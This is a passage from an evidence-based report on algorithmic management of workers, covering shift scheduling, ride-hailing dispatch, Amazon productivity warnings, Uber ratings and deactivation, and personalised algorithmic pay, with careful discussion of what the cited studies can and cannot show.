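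People who answer an advertisement about their job may have more to complain about than those who scroll past it, although Schneider and Harknett adjusted their sample to resemble the national workforce. Workers with health problems or chaotic home lives may also end up in the jobs with the worst schedules. The surveys are further limited as evidence about algorithmic management because they measure how stable a schedule is but not what produced it, and managers who schedule by hand can also cancel shifts.

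A randomised trial at the clothing retailer Gap gives better evidence on cause and effect. Williams, Susan Lambert and Saravanan Kesavan randomly chose 19 of 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago to adopt five practices between November 2015 and August 2016. Managers in these stores tried to keep shift times the same across the week and to give each person the same shifts every week. They offered a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Some stores also received extra staff hours at times when the researchers' analysis suggested they were losing sales.

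The first report estimated that median sales rose by 7%. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller increase of 3.3%, along with a 1.8% fall in labour, which together raised productivity by 5.1%. The later estimates are the better guide, and they are still large for a shop. They compare all the stores that the researchers chose for the practices with all those they did not, even though each practice was voluntary and many managers adopted them only in part. Adjusting for how far stores adhered to the practices gives a gain of 16.4%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. That is what might be achieved with full adoption, which most stores did not reach.

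Sales rose because staff turned more visitors into buyers and sold them more expensive items. Labour fell mainly because people came to work on time, so stores paid for less extra work to cover the gaps. One manager explained that an employee who worked every Tuesday already knew which promotional signs to put up. The example above left these costs out of c_j. Williams and colleagues say that most scheduling algorithms originated in research on scheduling factory machines. Unlike machines, workers can lose their child care when their hours change.

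Changes in customer traffic also explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours in the trial, which casts doubt on the idea that shops need unstable hours because customers are unpredictable. Store managers blamed headquarters for much of the rest, citing inaccurate shipment information, last-minute changes to promotions and visits by senior executives, none of which a better demand forecast would have removed.

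The Gap trial didn't compare software with human schedulers, and it can't show which of the five practices mattered. The extra staff hours, which cost only about $31,200 in total, might account for some of the additional sales. Gap had also introduced two weeks' notice and abolished on-call shifts in all its American stores just before the trial began. The results therefore show the effect of adding further stability, and could understate the benefit for a firm that starts with three days' notice. Staff gained less than the shops did, as their hours became modestly more consistent but did not increase on average. In a 2019 follow-up, the same researchers reported better sleep among staff in the stores that changed.

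### Matching jobs to workers

On ride-hailing and delivery platforms, workers are already on the road and jobs arrive one at a time. The simplest rule is to send the nearest free driver to each passenger as soon as the request comes in. A platform can often do better by waiting a few seconds and matching all the requests and free drivers in an area together.

Suppose driver A is two minutes from Priya and three minutes from Tom, while driver B is four minutes from Priya and twelve from Tom. Priya asks for a ride a moment before Tom. A simple rule that assigns the nearest available driver to each request as it arrives sends A to Priya and B to Tom, for a total pick-up time of 14 minutes. If the platform waits for both requests, it can send B to Priya and A to Tom, for a total of seven minutes.

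With many drivers and passengers, the program minimises Σ w_ij y_ij, where w_ij is the time driver i needs to reach passenger j, and y_ij is 1 if the program pairs them and 0 otherwise. Each driver can have at most one passenger, and each passenger gets one driver if there are enough drivers. A longer window for collecting requests gives the program more pairs to choose from but makes every passenger wait, so the window has to be short. Delivery platforms have a harder matching problem, since a courier can carry two orders at once and a meal is not ready when the customer orders it.

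The best match for the whole area may be a poor one for a particular driver. In the example, A has to drive past a nearer passenger, and the app doesn't explain why. If A refuses, the only other driver is twelve minutes from Tom, so the platform has a reason to discourage refusals that is unrelated to how well A drives.

*Algorithmic Management* reviews several studies from 2015 to 2020 that describe how platforms directed work. Ride-hailing drivers were formally free to choose their trips, but they lacked the time and information to choose well. Lee and co-authors found that American drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a trip, with a map zoomed in so closely that it was hard to tell where the passenger was. Other researchers reported that Uber withheld the fare and the destination until the driver had accepted. A British journalist who drove for Uber had to accept 80% of trips, and refusals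 could log him out of the app for ten minutes.

The same studies show limits to the software's control. Food couriers in Australia could take their own route, though the platform called or texted them if they went the wrong way or took too long. One courier said, "you just do what you're told by the app". Deliveroo riders in Edinburgh, by contrast, still chose their routes based on local geography and risk. In Germany, Deliveroo and Foodora employed human dispatchers who watched orders in real time and dealt with problems.

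### Setting the pace

In an Amazon warehouse, one instruction can contain the task, the route and the time allowed. Studies of sites in Italy and Britain, also in *Algorithmic Management*, describe software that chooses the next item based on how far away it is and whether other workers might be in the way. The scanner shows the route step by step, the item's position on the shelf and a time limit, usually about a minute. The worker scans the item and the box it goes into, and the next instruction appears.

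Software can speed up work even without setting a time limit, by removing the gaps between tasks. Someone who takes 50 seconds to pick an item and 10 seconds to find out what comes next completes 60 picks an hour. If a scanner supplies the next task immediately, the same person completes 72 without moving any faster. Those 10 seconds were also a chance to rest, though the employer may have seen them as waste.

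Automated direction can also protect workers. Amazon has equipped some delivery vans with cameras that direct drivers to slow down when they speed and to take a 15-minute break if the camera detects yawning.

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied how Amazon warehouse workers respond to imposed rates. Over two years they followed workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers. The labour the system tracked often differed from the labour people had done, and somebody had to reconcile the two by hand. Workers also used what they called "tricks" to manage their recorded rate.

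Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks with the games that sociologist Michael Burawoy described at an aircraft parts factory. Machine operators there competed to beat their quotas, partly for extra pay and partly to make a dull day pass. The game gave them some control over their work and also increased the firm's output. The comparison suggests that a worker who manipulates the numbers may be accepting the target as well as resisting it. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common the tricks are or how they affect output, and workers who discuss their jobs online may be unusually critical or committed.

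### When people override the software

Workers and managers also depart from instructions openly, often because they think they know better. Three large studies measured whether they did.

*Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) examined 2.4 million readings of medical scans. A system put cases into each radiologist's queue, but the doctors could take them in a different order. They tended to start with cases they expected to be quick, or to group similar ones together, and both habits made them slower overall. The doctors did speed up when similar cases happened to follow one another in the queue, but the time spent looking through the queue and choosing a case seems to have outweighed the time saved by grouping. Reordering slowed experienced doctors less.

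In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses belonging to the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software told packers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Packers ignored the advice for 5.8% of packages, often by switching to a larger box. Sometimes they had found a better solution, and sometimes the software's arrangement was possible in theory but too fiddly to carry out. These overrides slowed the work, but the researchers used them to train a program that predicted which packages would cause trouble, and had the software suggest a larger box for those. In a randomised trial, this reduced the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut packing time by 4.5%.

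In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (2020), Kesavan, who also worked on the Gap trial, and Tarun Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer where merchants could override software that made stocking decisions. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, for which the software had little historical data.

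In these three studies, overrides helped when people had information that the software lacked, and did harm when the software already had plenty of data or when deviating took time. None of the studies concerns rotas, but the same reasoning should apply. A store manager should probably add staff for a Saturday street festival that the software doesn't know about, but probably shouldn't cut staff on an ordinary Tuesday on a hunch. A firm that forbids all overrides prevents the bad ones but also loses the information behind the good ones.

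### Direction and working conditions

The Joint Research Centre's AIM-WORK survey covered direction in more detail than any other large survey. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report that software assigns tasks to 21% of EU workers, gives 10% instructions they must follow and sets the speed of work for 5%. In call centres, software assigns tasks to 35% of workers and sets the speed for 15%, though these figures are based on only 69 respondents. Workers whose only digital tool is a mobile device experience far more algorithmic direction than those who use computers.

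Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used this survey to compare individual practices. Algorithmic management as a whole was associated with less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. Practices that direct how people carry out a task and how fast had the strongest association with lost discretion and more intense work. Exposure to several practices at once tended to make the outcomes worse.

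An earlier analysis of the same data by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues combined the direction practices into one index, which had almost no correlation with autonomy (−0.04), the ability to take breaks (−0.04) or stress (0.03). The index probably understates the effect, because it gives most weight to automated shifts and instructions and much less to speed. Rare practices also produce small correlations even when they strongly affect the workers subject to them. If the 5% of workers whose speed a device sets had autonomy half a standard deviation below everyone else's, the correlation across all workers would be only about −0.11. As with monitoring, neither analysis shows that software caused any difference.

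Eurofound's results seem to conflict with this. Of its three functions, automated task allocation has the weakest association with job strain, and scheduling and monitoring have the strongest. Differences between the survey questions explain much of the conflict. Eurofound asked whether a computer program allocates tasks, but did not treat automated instructions or speed as separate functions. Its measure of task allocation therefore includes both a claims handler whose software chooses the next file but who decides alone how to deal with it, and a warehouse worker whose scanner dictates every step. In AIM-WORK, both would say yes to the question about tasks, but only the warehouse worker would also say yes to those about instructions and speed, where Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani found the strongest associations.

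The studies also measure different outcomes. Job strain weighs demands against resources, so a practice that raises both can leave the balance much the same. Eurofound finds that automated task allocation is associated with new tasks and more interaction with colleagues, some of which might make a job better. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani looked at discretion directly, and a worker with a light workload can lose discretion without being strained. Two smaller differences are that AIM-WORK used yes-or-no questions instead of measuring degree, and that Eurofound's analysis of strain leaves out the self-employed.

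Eurofound links automated scheduling both to more strained jobs and, weakly, to milder consequences of strain. This may be because the software is common in sectors with difficult hours, such as transport, but produces somewhat fairer or more predictable rotas than a busy supervisor would. The survey did not cover how much notice workers get of their shifts, which the Gap trial and the Shift Project suggest is important.

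Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found that combinations of digital monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with poor job quality almost entirely in Central and Eastern Europe, while results in Western countries were generally neutral. They attribute the difference to labour market institutions, which could include unions and employment law. Western firms may also use the software in different kinds of jobs, or may have treated workers better before installing it.

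## Rating, ranking and dismissal

Employers can enforce the pace their software sets by penalizing workers who fall behind. A worker whose score drops below a threshold is flagged, which might lead to a talk with a manager, a written warning, less work or dismissal. A person may or may not have to approve that step. Amazon's warehouses and Uber are the best documented cases, because of investigations, leaked documents and Uber's published rules.

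### Amazon's productivity warnings

The fullest account of Amazon's system is a highly critical report published in December 2024 by the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Amazon's lawyers told the Committee that the company compares each worker's speed every week with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may get a warning, and repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though Amazon says this is rare. The rule covers only entry-level workers with at least 160 hours' experience who spent at least five hours on the task that week.

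A rule that picks out the bottom 5% can flag somebody every week, however well the whole team works. If rank depended only on luck, a worker would have a 92% chance of landing in the bottom 5% at least once in 50 weeks, and a 46% chance of landing there at least three times. In practice, slower workers are flagged more often, but a run of heavy items or a broken conveyor can put an average worker in the bottom 5%. In 2020 Amazon limited the rule to people who also worked at half the expected rate or less. The Committee could not establish whether that condition still applies.

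Amazon's targets also depend on what other workers do. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers* describes an internal guide to a system called ADAPT, which sets the expected rate at the level that 75% of workers reach. Workers in the bottom 5% can receive written warnings. The third warning is the final one, and dismissal can follow. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon defends such targets by saying they require only what the vast majority of a site's staff already achieve.

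That is correct in any one week, but the target can rise as the workforce changes. Suppose four people pick 80, 90, 100 and 110 items an hour, so that three of the four reach 90. If the slowest leaves and the replacement picks 105, three of the four now reach 100, and that becomes the target. The person who picks 90 now misses it without having slowed down. One Canadian worker told PressProgress that often only one or two people hit the target, which doesn't fit the 75% rule. Managers may be quoting higher targets than the formal ones.

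Amazon's accounts of who decides on warnings and dismissals differ. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) quotes a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system generates warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The lawyer also wrote that "hundreds" of workers had been dismissed for low productivity at one site in about a year. Amazon told Lecher that supervisors could override the process, and told the radio station KUOW that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people. Both accounts could describe a system in which a warning goes ahead unless a manager stops it.

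Managers can excuse idle time that the system records. In one case from December 2023, the system recorded 48 minutes of unexplained inactivity, and the worker told a manager that he had gone to the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning for the other 34. The Senate HELP Committee found that such conversations could take place days or weeks after the inactivity, which made it hard for workers to defend themselves. At least one worker carried a notebook to keep a record.

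Amazon also ranks workers without threatening them directly. One manager's message told a packer that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour and ranked 8th out of 63. Kiosks in some buildings show each worker's percentile, and games at workstations have leaderboards. According to an internal auditing tool, workers who play the games are 20% more productive than those who don't. Playing is optional, though, so the difference may exist because keener workers are more likely to play. Amazon says the games are meant to make work more engaging, not faster.

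When Amazon paused its speed and quality warnings at the start of the pandemic, warehouse managers issued more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. The pandemic may have caused some of these, but the increase suggests that managers who lose one means of discipline will turn to another.

### Uber's ratings and fraud checks

Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), an American driver's rating is the average of the last 500 ratings from passengers. A driver whose average falls below the city's minimum can lose access to the app, usually after a warning, and may be able to regain it by taking a course. The policy doesn't give the minimum, but documents leaked in 2015 put it at 4.6 out of 5, according to the travel site The Points Guy.

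A driver who averages 4.6 over 500 ratings has received 200 fewer stars than the maximum. Fifty one-star ratings would produce this average if all the others were five stars, but so would 200 four-star ratings from passengers who thought the ride was good. A single one-star rating in place of a five-star one lowers an average over 500 ratings by only 0.008, but it lowers the average of a new driver with 20 ratings by 0.2.

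According to Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), the company excludes some ratings from a driver's average, including low ratings from abusive passengers and any rating with a complaint about the price, the traffic, the map or a mechanical problem with the car. The exclusion for complaints works only when the passenger gives a reason, so someone who gives two stars because of a traffic jam but doesn't say why still lowers the driver's score.

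Uber's *Fraudulent Use Policy*, by contrast, allows it to suspend an account and withhold earnings while it investigates. Automated systems and human specialists look for signs such as fake trips, deliberately long routes or tampering with the phone's location. Couriers can also come under suspicion if their deliveries often take much longer than the satellite-navigation estimate and other deliveries in the city. Neither policy gives a numerical threshold. Publishing one would help cheats avoid detection, but its absence leaves honest couriers unsure how long a delivery can take before it raises suspicion.

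In Colorado, where state law governs deactivation, drivers have 30 days to appeal and Uber normally has to answer within 14. Uber also promises that manual reviews will "always play a role", but this does not guarantee that a person approves each deactivation beforehand. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers on several platforms in India and found that chat support worked badly for penalties and deactivations. The workers wanted their cases to reach a person by a fixed deadline.

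### Performance reviews in offices

Employers have published much less about AI in office performance reviews. Almog and colleagues note that firms are starting to use it there, but as of 2026 no office system with a known threshold has been documented well enough to compare with Amazon's or Uber's. In the simplest arrangement, a language model would draft the review from project records and colleagues' comments, and a manager would edit and sign it. There might be no threshold, and the software would influence the review through what it included in the draft.

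Some valuable office work leaves little trace in the records used for algorithmic evaluation. In *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, Konjen (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that such evaluation tends to leave out mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions because they are hard to measure. Language models can take in written feedback from peers, which older software could not, but they will still miss help that nobody wrote down, which human managers overlook too.

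### How often a flag is wrong

Even a fairly accurate rule for flagging underperformers can be wrong about most of the people it flags if underperformance is rare. Suppose that 50 of a firm's 1,000 workers underperform, and that a rule flags 80% of them (40 people) and 10% of the other 950 (95 people). Only 40 of the 135 flagged workers, about 30%, underperform. A manager who knows that the rule is right about 90% of good workers could easily assume that 90% of its flags are right.

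One remedy is to act only on people whom the rule flags several times in a row. Errors caused by pure luck, such as a bad day or a faulty scanner, rarely affect the same person twice. But some errors have a lasting cause, such as a feature of the worker's job or health that lowers their score every time. The table compares pure luck with a case in which the cause is lasting for half of the 95 wrongly flagged workers.

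| Flags in a row | Underperformers flagged | Others flagged, errors all luck | Share of flags that are right | Others flagged, half with a lasting cause | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 95 | 30% | 95 | 30% |
| Two | 32 | 10 | 77% | 50 | 39% |
| Three | 26 | 1 | 96% | 48 | 35% |

When the errors come from luck, requiring a second flag makes the rule far more reliable, but it then misses 18 of the 50 underperformers instead of 10. When half the errors have a lasting cause, waiting for more flags hardly helps. Requiring a third flag makes the results slightly worse, because the rule misses more real underperformers but still catches nearly all of the workers with a permanent disadvantage. A sequence of warnings like Amazon's therefore protects people from bad luck but not from a lasting disadvantage. One deaf worker told the Senate HELP Committee that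 he had to stop working whenever he signed to communicate, which lowered his rate however many weeks Amazon measured it. By his account, Amazon eventually dismissed him for breaking its rules about time.

A check that uses different information can catch lasting errors. Suppose a manager talks to all 135 flagged workers, clears 80% of those flagged wrongly, and mistakenly clears 10% of the real underperformers. That leaves 36 underperformers and 19 others, so 65% of the remaining flags are right. If the manager reviews only one flag in five and approves the rest, 39 underperformers and 80 others remain, and the share falls to 33%, compared with 30% without any review.

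Without such a check, workers on medical leave can be sent dismissal notices by mistake, as appears to have happened at Amazon. A human resources employee told the Committee that she used to go through a daily list of workers with negative leave balances and remove those she knew to be on approved leave. The company then automated the process. The Committee found that workers recovering from injuries had received dismissal notices for "job abandonment", some of them apparently because the time-tracking system had counted their medical leave as unauthorised absence.

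Reviewers may also defer to the software without meaning to. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) set up a workplace in the computer game Minecraft, where 382 players tried to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, for a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents. Human managers working alone rated 46% of the performances as advanced, while a program that followed human-written rules gave that rating to 1%. Human managers who saw the program's recommendation before rating gave it to 31%.

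The reviewers in this experiment kept a good deal of their own judgement, and the bonuses they paid were not significantly lower than those paid by managers working alone. But a reviewer who has seen the program's score is no longer an independent check on it, because the reviewer's assessment partly reflects the program's mistakes. A firm could ask managers for their own assessment before showing them the score.

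### Favouritism and customer bias

The main argument for letting software judge workers is that it applies the same rule to everyone. A supervisor may go easy on friends or hold a grudge, but a weekly comparison of scan rates doesn't depend on personal relationships. Almog and colleagues make a similar point about language models, since a firm can use the same fixed model to evaluate every worker. But favouritism can return wherever managers have discretion over the result. For example, the manager who excused 14 minutes of idle time could have excused 30 for someone else.

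Consistency also does not remove bias in the data. *A Bottom-Up End-User Intelligent Assistant Approach to Empower Gig Workers* (2022) cites research in which workers from racial minorities received lower ratings and more complaints, which can affect the tasks they get and lead to deactivation. *Designing Individualized Policy and Technology Interventions to Improve Gig Work Conditions* (2023) summarises findings from two platforms for hiring freelancers, where Black men had significantly lower ratings on TaskRabbit and 32% fewer reviews on Fiverr.

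Groups of workers may receive different ratings because they do different jobs or work in different places, so a gap alone does not prove that customers are prejudiced. *Unmasking Hiring Bias* (2025) reports that on online freelance marketplaces, women were 51.2% more likely than men to receive a rating below five stars, and Indian freelancers did worse than Americans. In a hiring experiment using profiles with the same skills and pay, Americans still had a strong advantage, but women were slightly more likely than men to be selected. The experiment is therefore evidence of bias by country, while the gap between men's and women's ratings could come from prejudice when customers rate the work, from differences in the jobs, or from both.

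A minimum rating can turn a small amount of passenger prejudice into a dismissal. Suppose two drivers give identical service and would both average 4.65 without prejudice. If 2% of passengers are prejudiced against one of them and give one star instead of five, that driver's average falls by 0.08 to 4.57, below a minimum of 4.6. Uber says that it excludes ratings from overly negative or biased riders. A company can easily spot a passenger who gives everyone one star, but to find one who marks down only some ethnic groups, it would need many ratings from that passenger and data on the drivers' ethnicity.

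### Judgement by a person or by a program

People often accept a program's decision more calmly than a person's. In the Minecraft experiment, players managed by the rule-based program earned an average of 18 cents a round, compared with 29 cents under human managers, yet they rated their treatment as equally fair and stayed as motivated. Players who were rated below their own estimate of their skill felt this was unfair when the manager was human, but much less so when it was the program. Dong and colleagues think people are less likely to see disrespect in a decision that no person made.

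Players' motivation and their perception of fairness both fell under a second program, which the researchers had trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos and which paid only 11 cents a round. The human managers' ratings were not necessarily correct either, since they rated 46% of performances as advanced when only 31% of the players described themselves that way. A 40-minute session with young, mostly male gamers is also weak evidence of how someone would feel after a year of low ratings.

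*An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals* (Corgnet) found a similar pattern for dismissal. In this laboratory study, either a human boss or an algorithm chose which of two workers to dismiss, and dismissed workers reacted more negatively to the boss's decision. However, the algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while the boss could choose freely. Workers may have objected to the boss's discretion rather than to a human making the decision. If so, a human manager bound by a clear rule might provoke no more anger than software.

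Believing that an algorithm is in charge can also affect effort, though the best-known field result concerns task assignment, not evaluation. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in a Chinese warehouse in which workers who believed an algorithm had assigned their work considered the process fairer and were 15.6% to 17.9% more productive than those who received their assignments from a manager. In the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues, by contrast, people who expected a language model to judge them wrote captions of lower quality for their length. In a pilot, that finding held even after the researchers accounted for which evaluator people preferred, so dislike of AI does not seem to explain it.

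Clear rules may matter more than who applies them, but the evidence is thin. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 464 Indian gig workers about training, pay and other supportive practices. The link between these practices and performance was weakest among workers who reported moderate algorithmic control, and stronger among those who reported light or heavy control. The researchers suggest that heavy control works when its rules are clear and workers can challenge decisions. Their questionnaire can't confirm that explanation because it mainly measured how intense the control was, not how clear the rules were.

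None of this shows how willing people are to contest a program's decision. Dong and colleagues switched off chat between workers and managers, and the workers could not talk to each other, so nobody could appeal or compare ratings. If people who feel less wronged also complain less, a firm that relies on appeals to find its mistakes will hear from fewer of the 95 workers it flagged in error.

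## Setting pay by algorithm

Employers can use pay as well as the threat of dismissal to secure cooperation, and software now calculates pay in several ways. The simplest is the piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit of work. Uber used a version of this when it started in Britain. The fare depended on the trip's distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. At 25%, a driver earned £15 from a £20 fare. Drivers could check the calculation, but they earned nothing while waiting for a request.

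Surge pay raises the rate at busy times and places to attract drivers. Law professor Veena Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), a study of ride-hailing drivers' pay in California, reports that the increase can differ between drivers in the same area. A driver and organiser told Dubal that when the median surge is 10, someone else might see 8.

Uber also offers time-limited bonuses called quests, such as $50 to $200 for completing a hundred rides in a week. Some drivers are offered no quest, and others are offered different amounts for the same target. One of Dubal's interviewees needed 96 rides to earn $100. That averages about a dollar a ride, but a driver who has completed 95 gets the $100 for one more. This gives the driver a strong reason to stay out late.

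In 2022 Uber began replacing per-mile and per-minute rates for American drivers with upfront fares, a single sum the app offers for each trip. It introduced a similar system, dynamic pricing, in London in February 2023. The driver's pay and the passenger's fare now vary independently, so Uber's share, the take rate, changes from trip to trip. Uber says the calculation uses the location, the time and the probability that someone will cancel, along with factors it does not disclose.

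In ordinary employment, software more often calculates a bonus. Amazon's delivery van drivers work for small contracting firms, which receive bonuses from Amazon based on a scorecard covering safety, reliability and quality. The firms depend on this money for wages and repairs. According to a 2022 White House document that Dubal cites, some drivers lost bonuses because the cameras in their vans penalised them when other cars cut in front of them.

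### Why past acceptances are worth money

Upfront offers let a company record which sums each driver accepts and refuses. Suppose one driver would do a job for 8 and another would do an identical job for 12. If the company has to make both the same offer, it must offer 12 to get both jobs done, which costs 24. If it knows each driver's minimum, it can offer 8 to one and 12 to the other, which costs 20. The company saves 4, all of it from the first driver's pay. Jyotsana Kala (2025) compares the practice to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most that customer would pay.

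A company could find the lowest pay a driver will accept by trial and error. If it knows only that a driver's minimum for a certain kind of trip is between 6 and 14, it can offer 10. If the driver accepts, it offers 8 for the next similar trip, and if the driver refuses that, it offers 9. After these three offers, the range of possible minimums is 1 wide instead of 8. Real minimums change with the hour, the traffic and how soon the rent is due, so the company would need many more offers, but a full-time driver receives many. Drivers who suspect this could turn down offers they would otherwise take, but they would lose the fare each time, and another driver may accept it.

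Personal offers can also increase the amount of work done. Suppose each job brings in 15, and one driver will work for 8 and the other for no less than 12. A company with a single rate earns 6 if it pays both drivers 12, and 7 if it offers 8 and only the first driver accepts, so it would offer 8 and leave the second customer without a ride. With personal offers it does both jobs and earns 10. The second driver now has work, but at the lowest pay they would accept. If each job brings in 20, the company would do both jobs even with a single rate, and personal offers only cut the first driver's pay from 12 to 8.

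Economists have a standard result for an employer that must pay everyone the same but has power over wages, meaning that it can pay less without losing all its workers. To attract more labour L, the employer has to raise the wage w for everybody it already employs. An extra worker therefore costs w plus the raise for the others, L × dw/dL. The employer stops hiring when this cost equals MRP, the amount the last worker adds to revenue. If ε is the percentage by which labour supply rises when pay rises by 1%, the cost of the raise equals w/ε, so MRP = w(1 + 1/ε), which gives

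w = MRP · ε/(1 + ε)

With ε = 4, the wage is 80% of MRP, so a worker who adds £25 an hour in revenue earns £20. The more easily workers can switch to a rival, the higher ε is and the closer the wage gets to the full £25.

An employer that can make personal offers does not have to raise everyone's pay to hire one more person. It can pay each worker the least they would accept, and keep hiring until the next worker's minimum equals MRP. A cruder method, which needs less data, is to sort workers into groups and apply the formula to each. If people who drive for extra cash have an ε of 4 and people who depend on the app have an ε of 1.5, the first group earns £20 an hour and the second £15 for equally valuable work. The theory therefore predicts that workers with the fewest alternatives would lose the most from personalised pay. It also implies that competition limits the practice, because a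 rival app could offer 9 to the driver who would accept 8.

### What drivers' records show

The most detailed evidence on what happened to pay comes from Britain. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers between 2016 and 2024, and compared pay before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. The drivers had requested their records from Uber under data protection law, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

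Drivers earned an average of £22.20 for each hour they were logged in and available in the year before the change, and £19.06 in the year after, a fall of 14%. Both figures are adjusted for inflation but don't deduct fuel, insurance or maintenance. Uber counts only the time drivers spend travelling to a passenger or carrying one, and by that measure hourly pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91. The two measures imply that paid time fell from about 60% of logged-in time to 53%, so longer waits caused roughly four-fifths of the loss. Drivers blamed the waits on the number of new recruits. A larger pool of idle drivers shortens passengers' waits and costs Uber almost nothing.

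Uber said that its take rate had stayed stable. The average did stay at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber's share of total fares can rise while its average rate stays the same, because it takes the highest percentages from the most expensive trips. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average rate is 25%, but Uber has kept £17 out of £50, or 34%. Drivers also earned less per minute on the trips where Uber's percentage was highest.

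Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber kept £8.47 per hour of driving, before its other costs, between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 after dynamic pricing was introduced, an increase of 38%. They say they adjusted their main pay figures for inflation, but do not say so for this one. British prices rose steeply between the two periods, so inflation may account for part of the increase.

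Among the 114 drivers with records for the full year on either side of the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had similar experience and hours. The drivers who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered, which doesn't fit the idea that the company learns to offer less to drivers who accept a lot. The difference was small, though, and higher acceptance could be a result of better offers as well as a cause. Drivers who joined after the change also earned more than those who had stayed through it.

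The evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and tested how well they predicted pay in later years. A model trained on 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 could not predict pay in 2023 at all. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' existing knowledge of which trips paid well had become much less useful. Yet a model trained on 2019 explained 83% of the variation in 2024, when dynamic pricing was in force. Uber had also changed the format of the records in 2022, which could have made the models less accurate.

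The study can't establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. The 258 drivers are also a small, self-selected group out of about 100,000 in Britain, and drivers who ask a campaigning organisation for help with their data may have had more trouble with Uber than others. The findings on how Uber splits fares are more reliable, because they come directly from its records of each trip.

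American estimates of the take rate vary widely. *FairFare* (2025), a project that collected drivers' data for labour organisers, found an average of 30% between January 2017 and August 2024. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found that the rate rose from 32% to 42% between the introduction of upfront fares and late 2024, according to Newser. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes a second study, in which Sherman used 50,000 trips by three veteran drivers in Florida and Texas and put the current rate above 50%. Uber has called his findings on take rates "wildly and historically misleading".

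Part of the dispute over Uber's take rate is about which costs to count. Uber deducts insurance and third-party fees before it calculates its share. Sherman examined 100 nearly identical trips by one driver on the same 60-mile route and found that the insurance and operating costs Uber reported ranged from $13.75 to $50. The day and time of the trip did not explain the differences, but costs were higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver earned less. If this pattern holds generally, a take rate calculated after these costs is a poor measure of what Uber keeps. One driver's trips aren't enough to establish that, or to determine whether Uber pays different drivers differently.

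### Does Uber pay drivers according to what they will accept?

Dubal calls the whole system "algorithmic wage discrimination", which she defines as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on location, behaviour, demand or supply. The definition includes the allocation of work, since a driver who gets fewer trips earns less per hour. It would also include surge pay, even if every driver in the area saw the same rate. Few people dispute that Uber's pay varies in this broad sense, but Uber denies the narrower accusation that it offers some drivers less because its data suggest they will accept less.

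Dubal spent more than eight years interviewing drivers who were organising in the San Francisco Bay Area and attending their meetings and protests. Many suspected that Uber slowed down their requests as they approached a bonus. One driver who needed 96 rides for a bonus waited 45 minutes for the last one, at ten at night in a popular area. The San Francisco Public Press reports that a third of the 2,552 American drivers surveyed by two campaign groups described the same slowdown. Drivers who are one ride short of a bonus may simply notice a wait that they would otherwise forget. Uber denies slowing down requests for drivers who decline cheap trips. It also objects that the survey, which recruited through Facebook and required at least ten hours of driving a week, left out many part-timers.

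Drivers have also compared offers directly. In 2023, two brothers sat in the same room with their Uber apps open and saw nearly identical jobs, but Uber offered one of them slightly more (WFDD, 2023). Other drivers have put their phones on one table with similar results. These tests are good evidence that pay for a trip can depend on who receives the offer, but they don't show why. Uber states on its website that it may test prices, according to *FairFare*, so the gap between the brothers could come from a random test or from an estimate of the least each would accept.

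In 2021 Uber denied to Worker Info Exchange that it varied prices based on user profiles, calling the suggestion "completely unfounded and factually incorrect". But in February 2024 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company was targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences and behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". That could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, or offering lower pay to drivers who rarely refuse trips.

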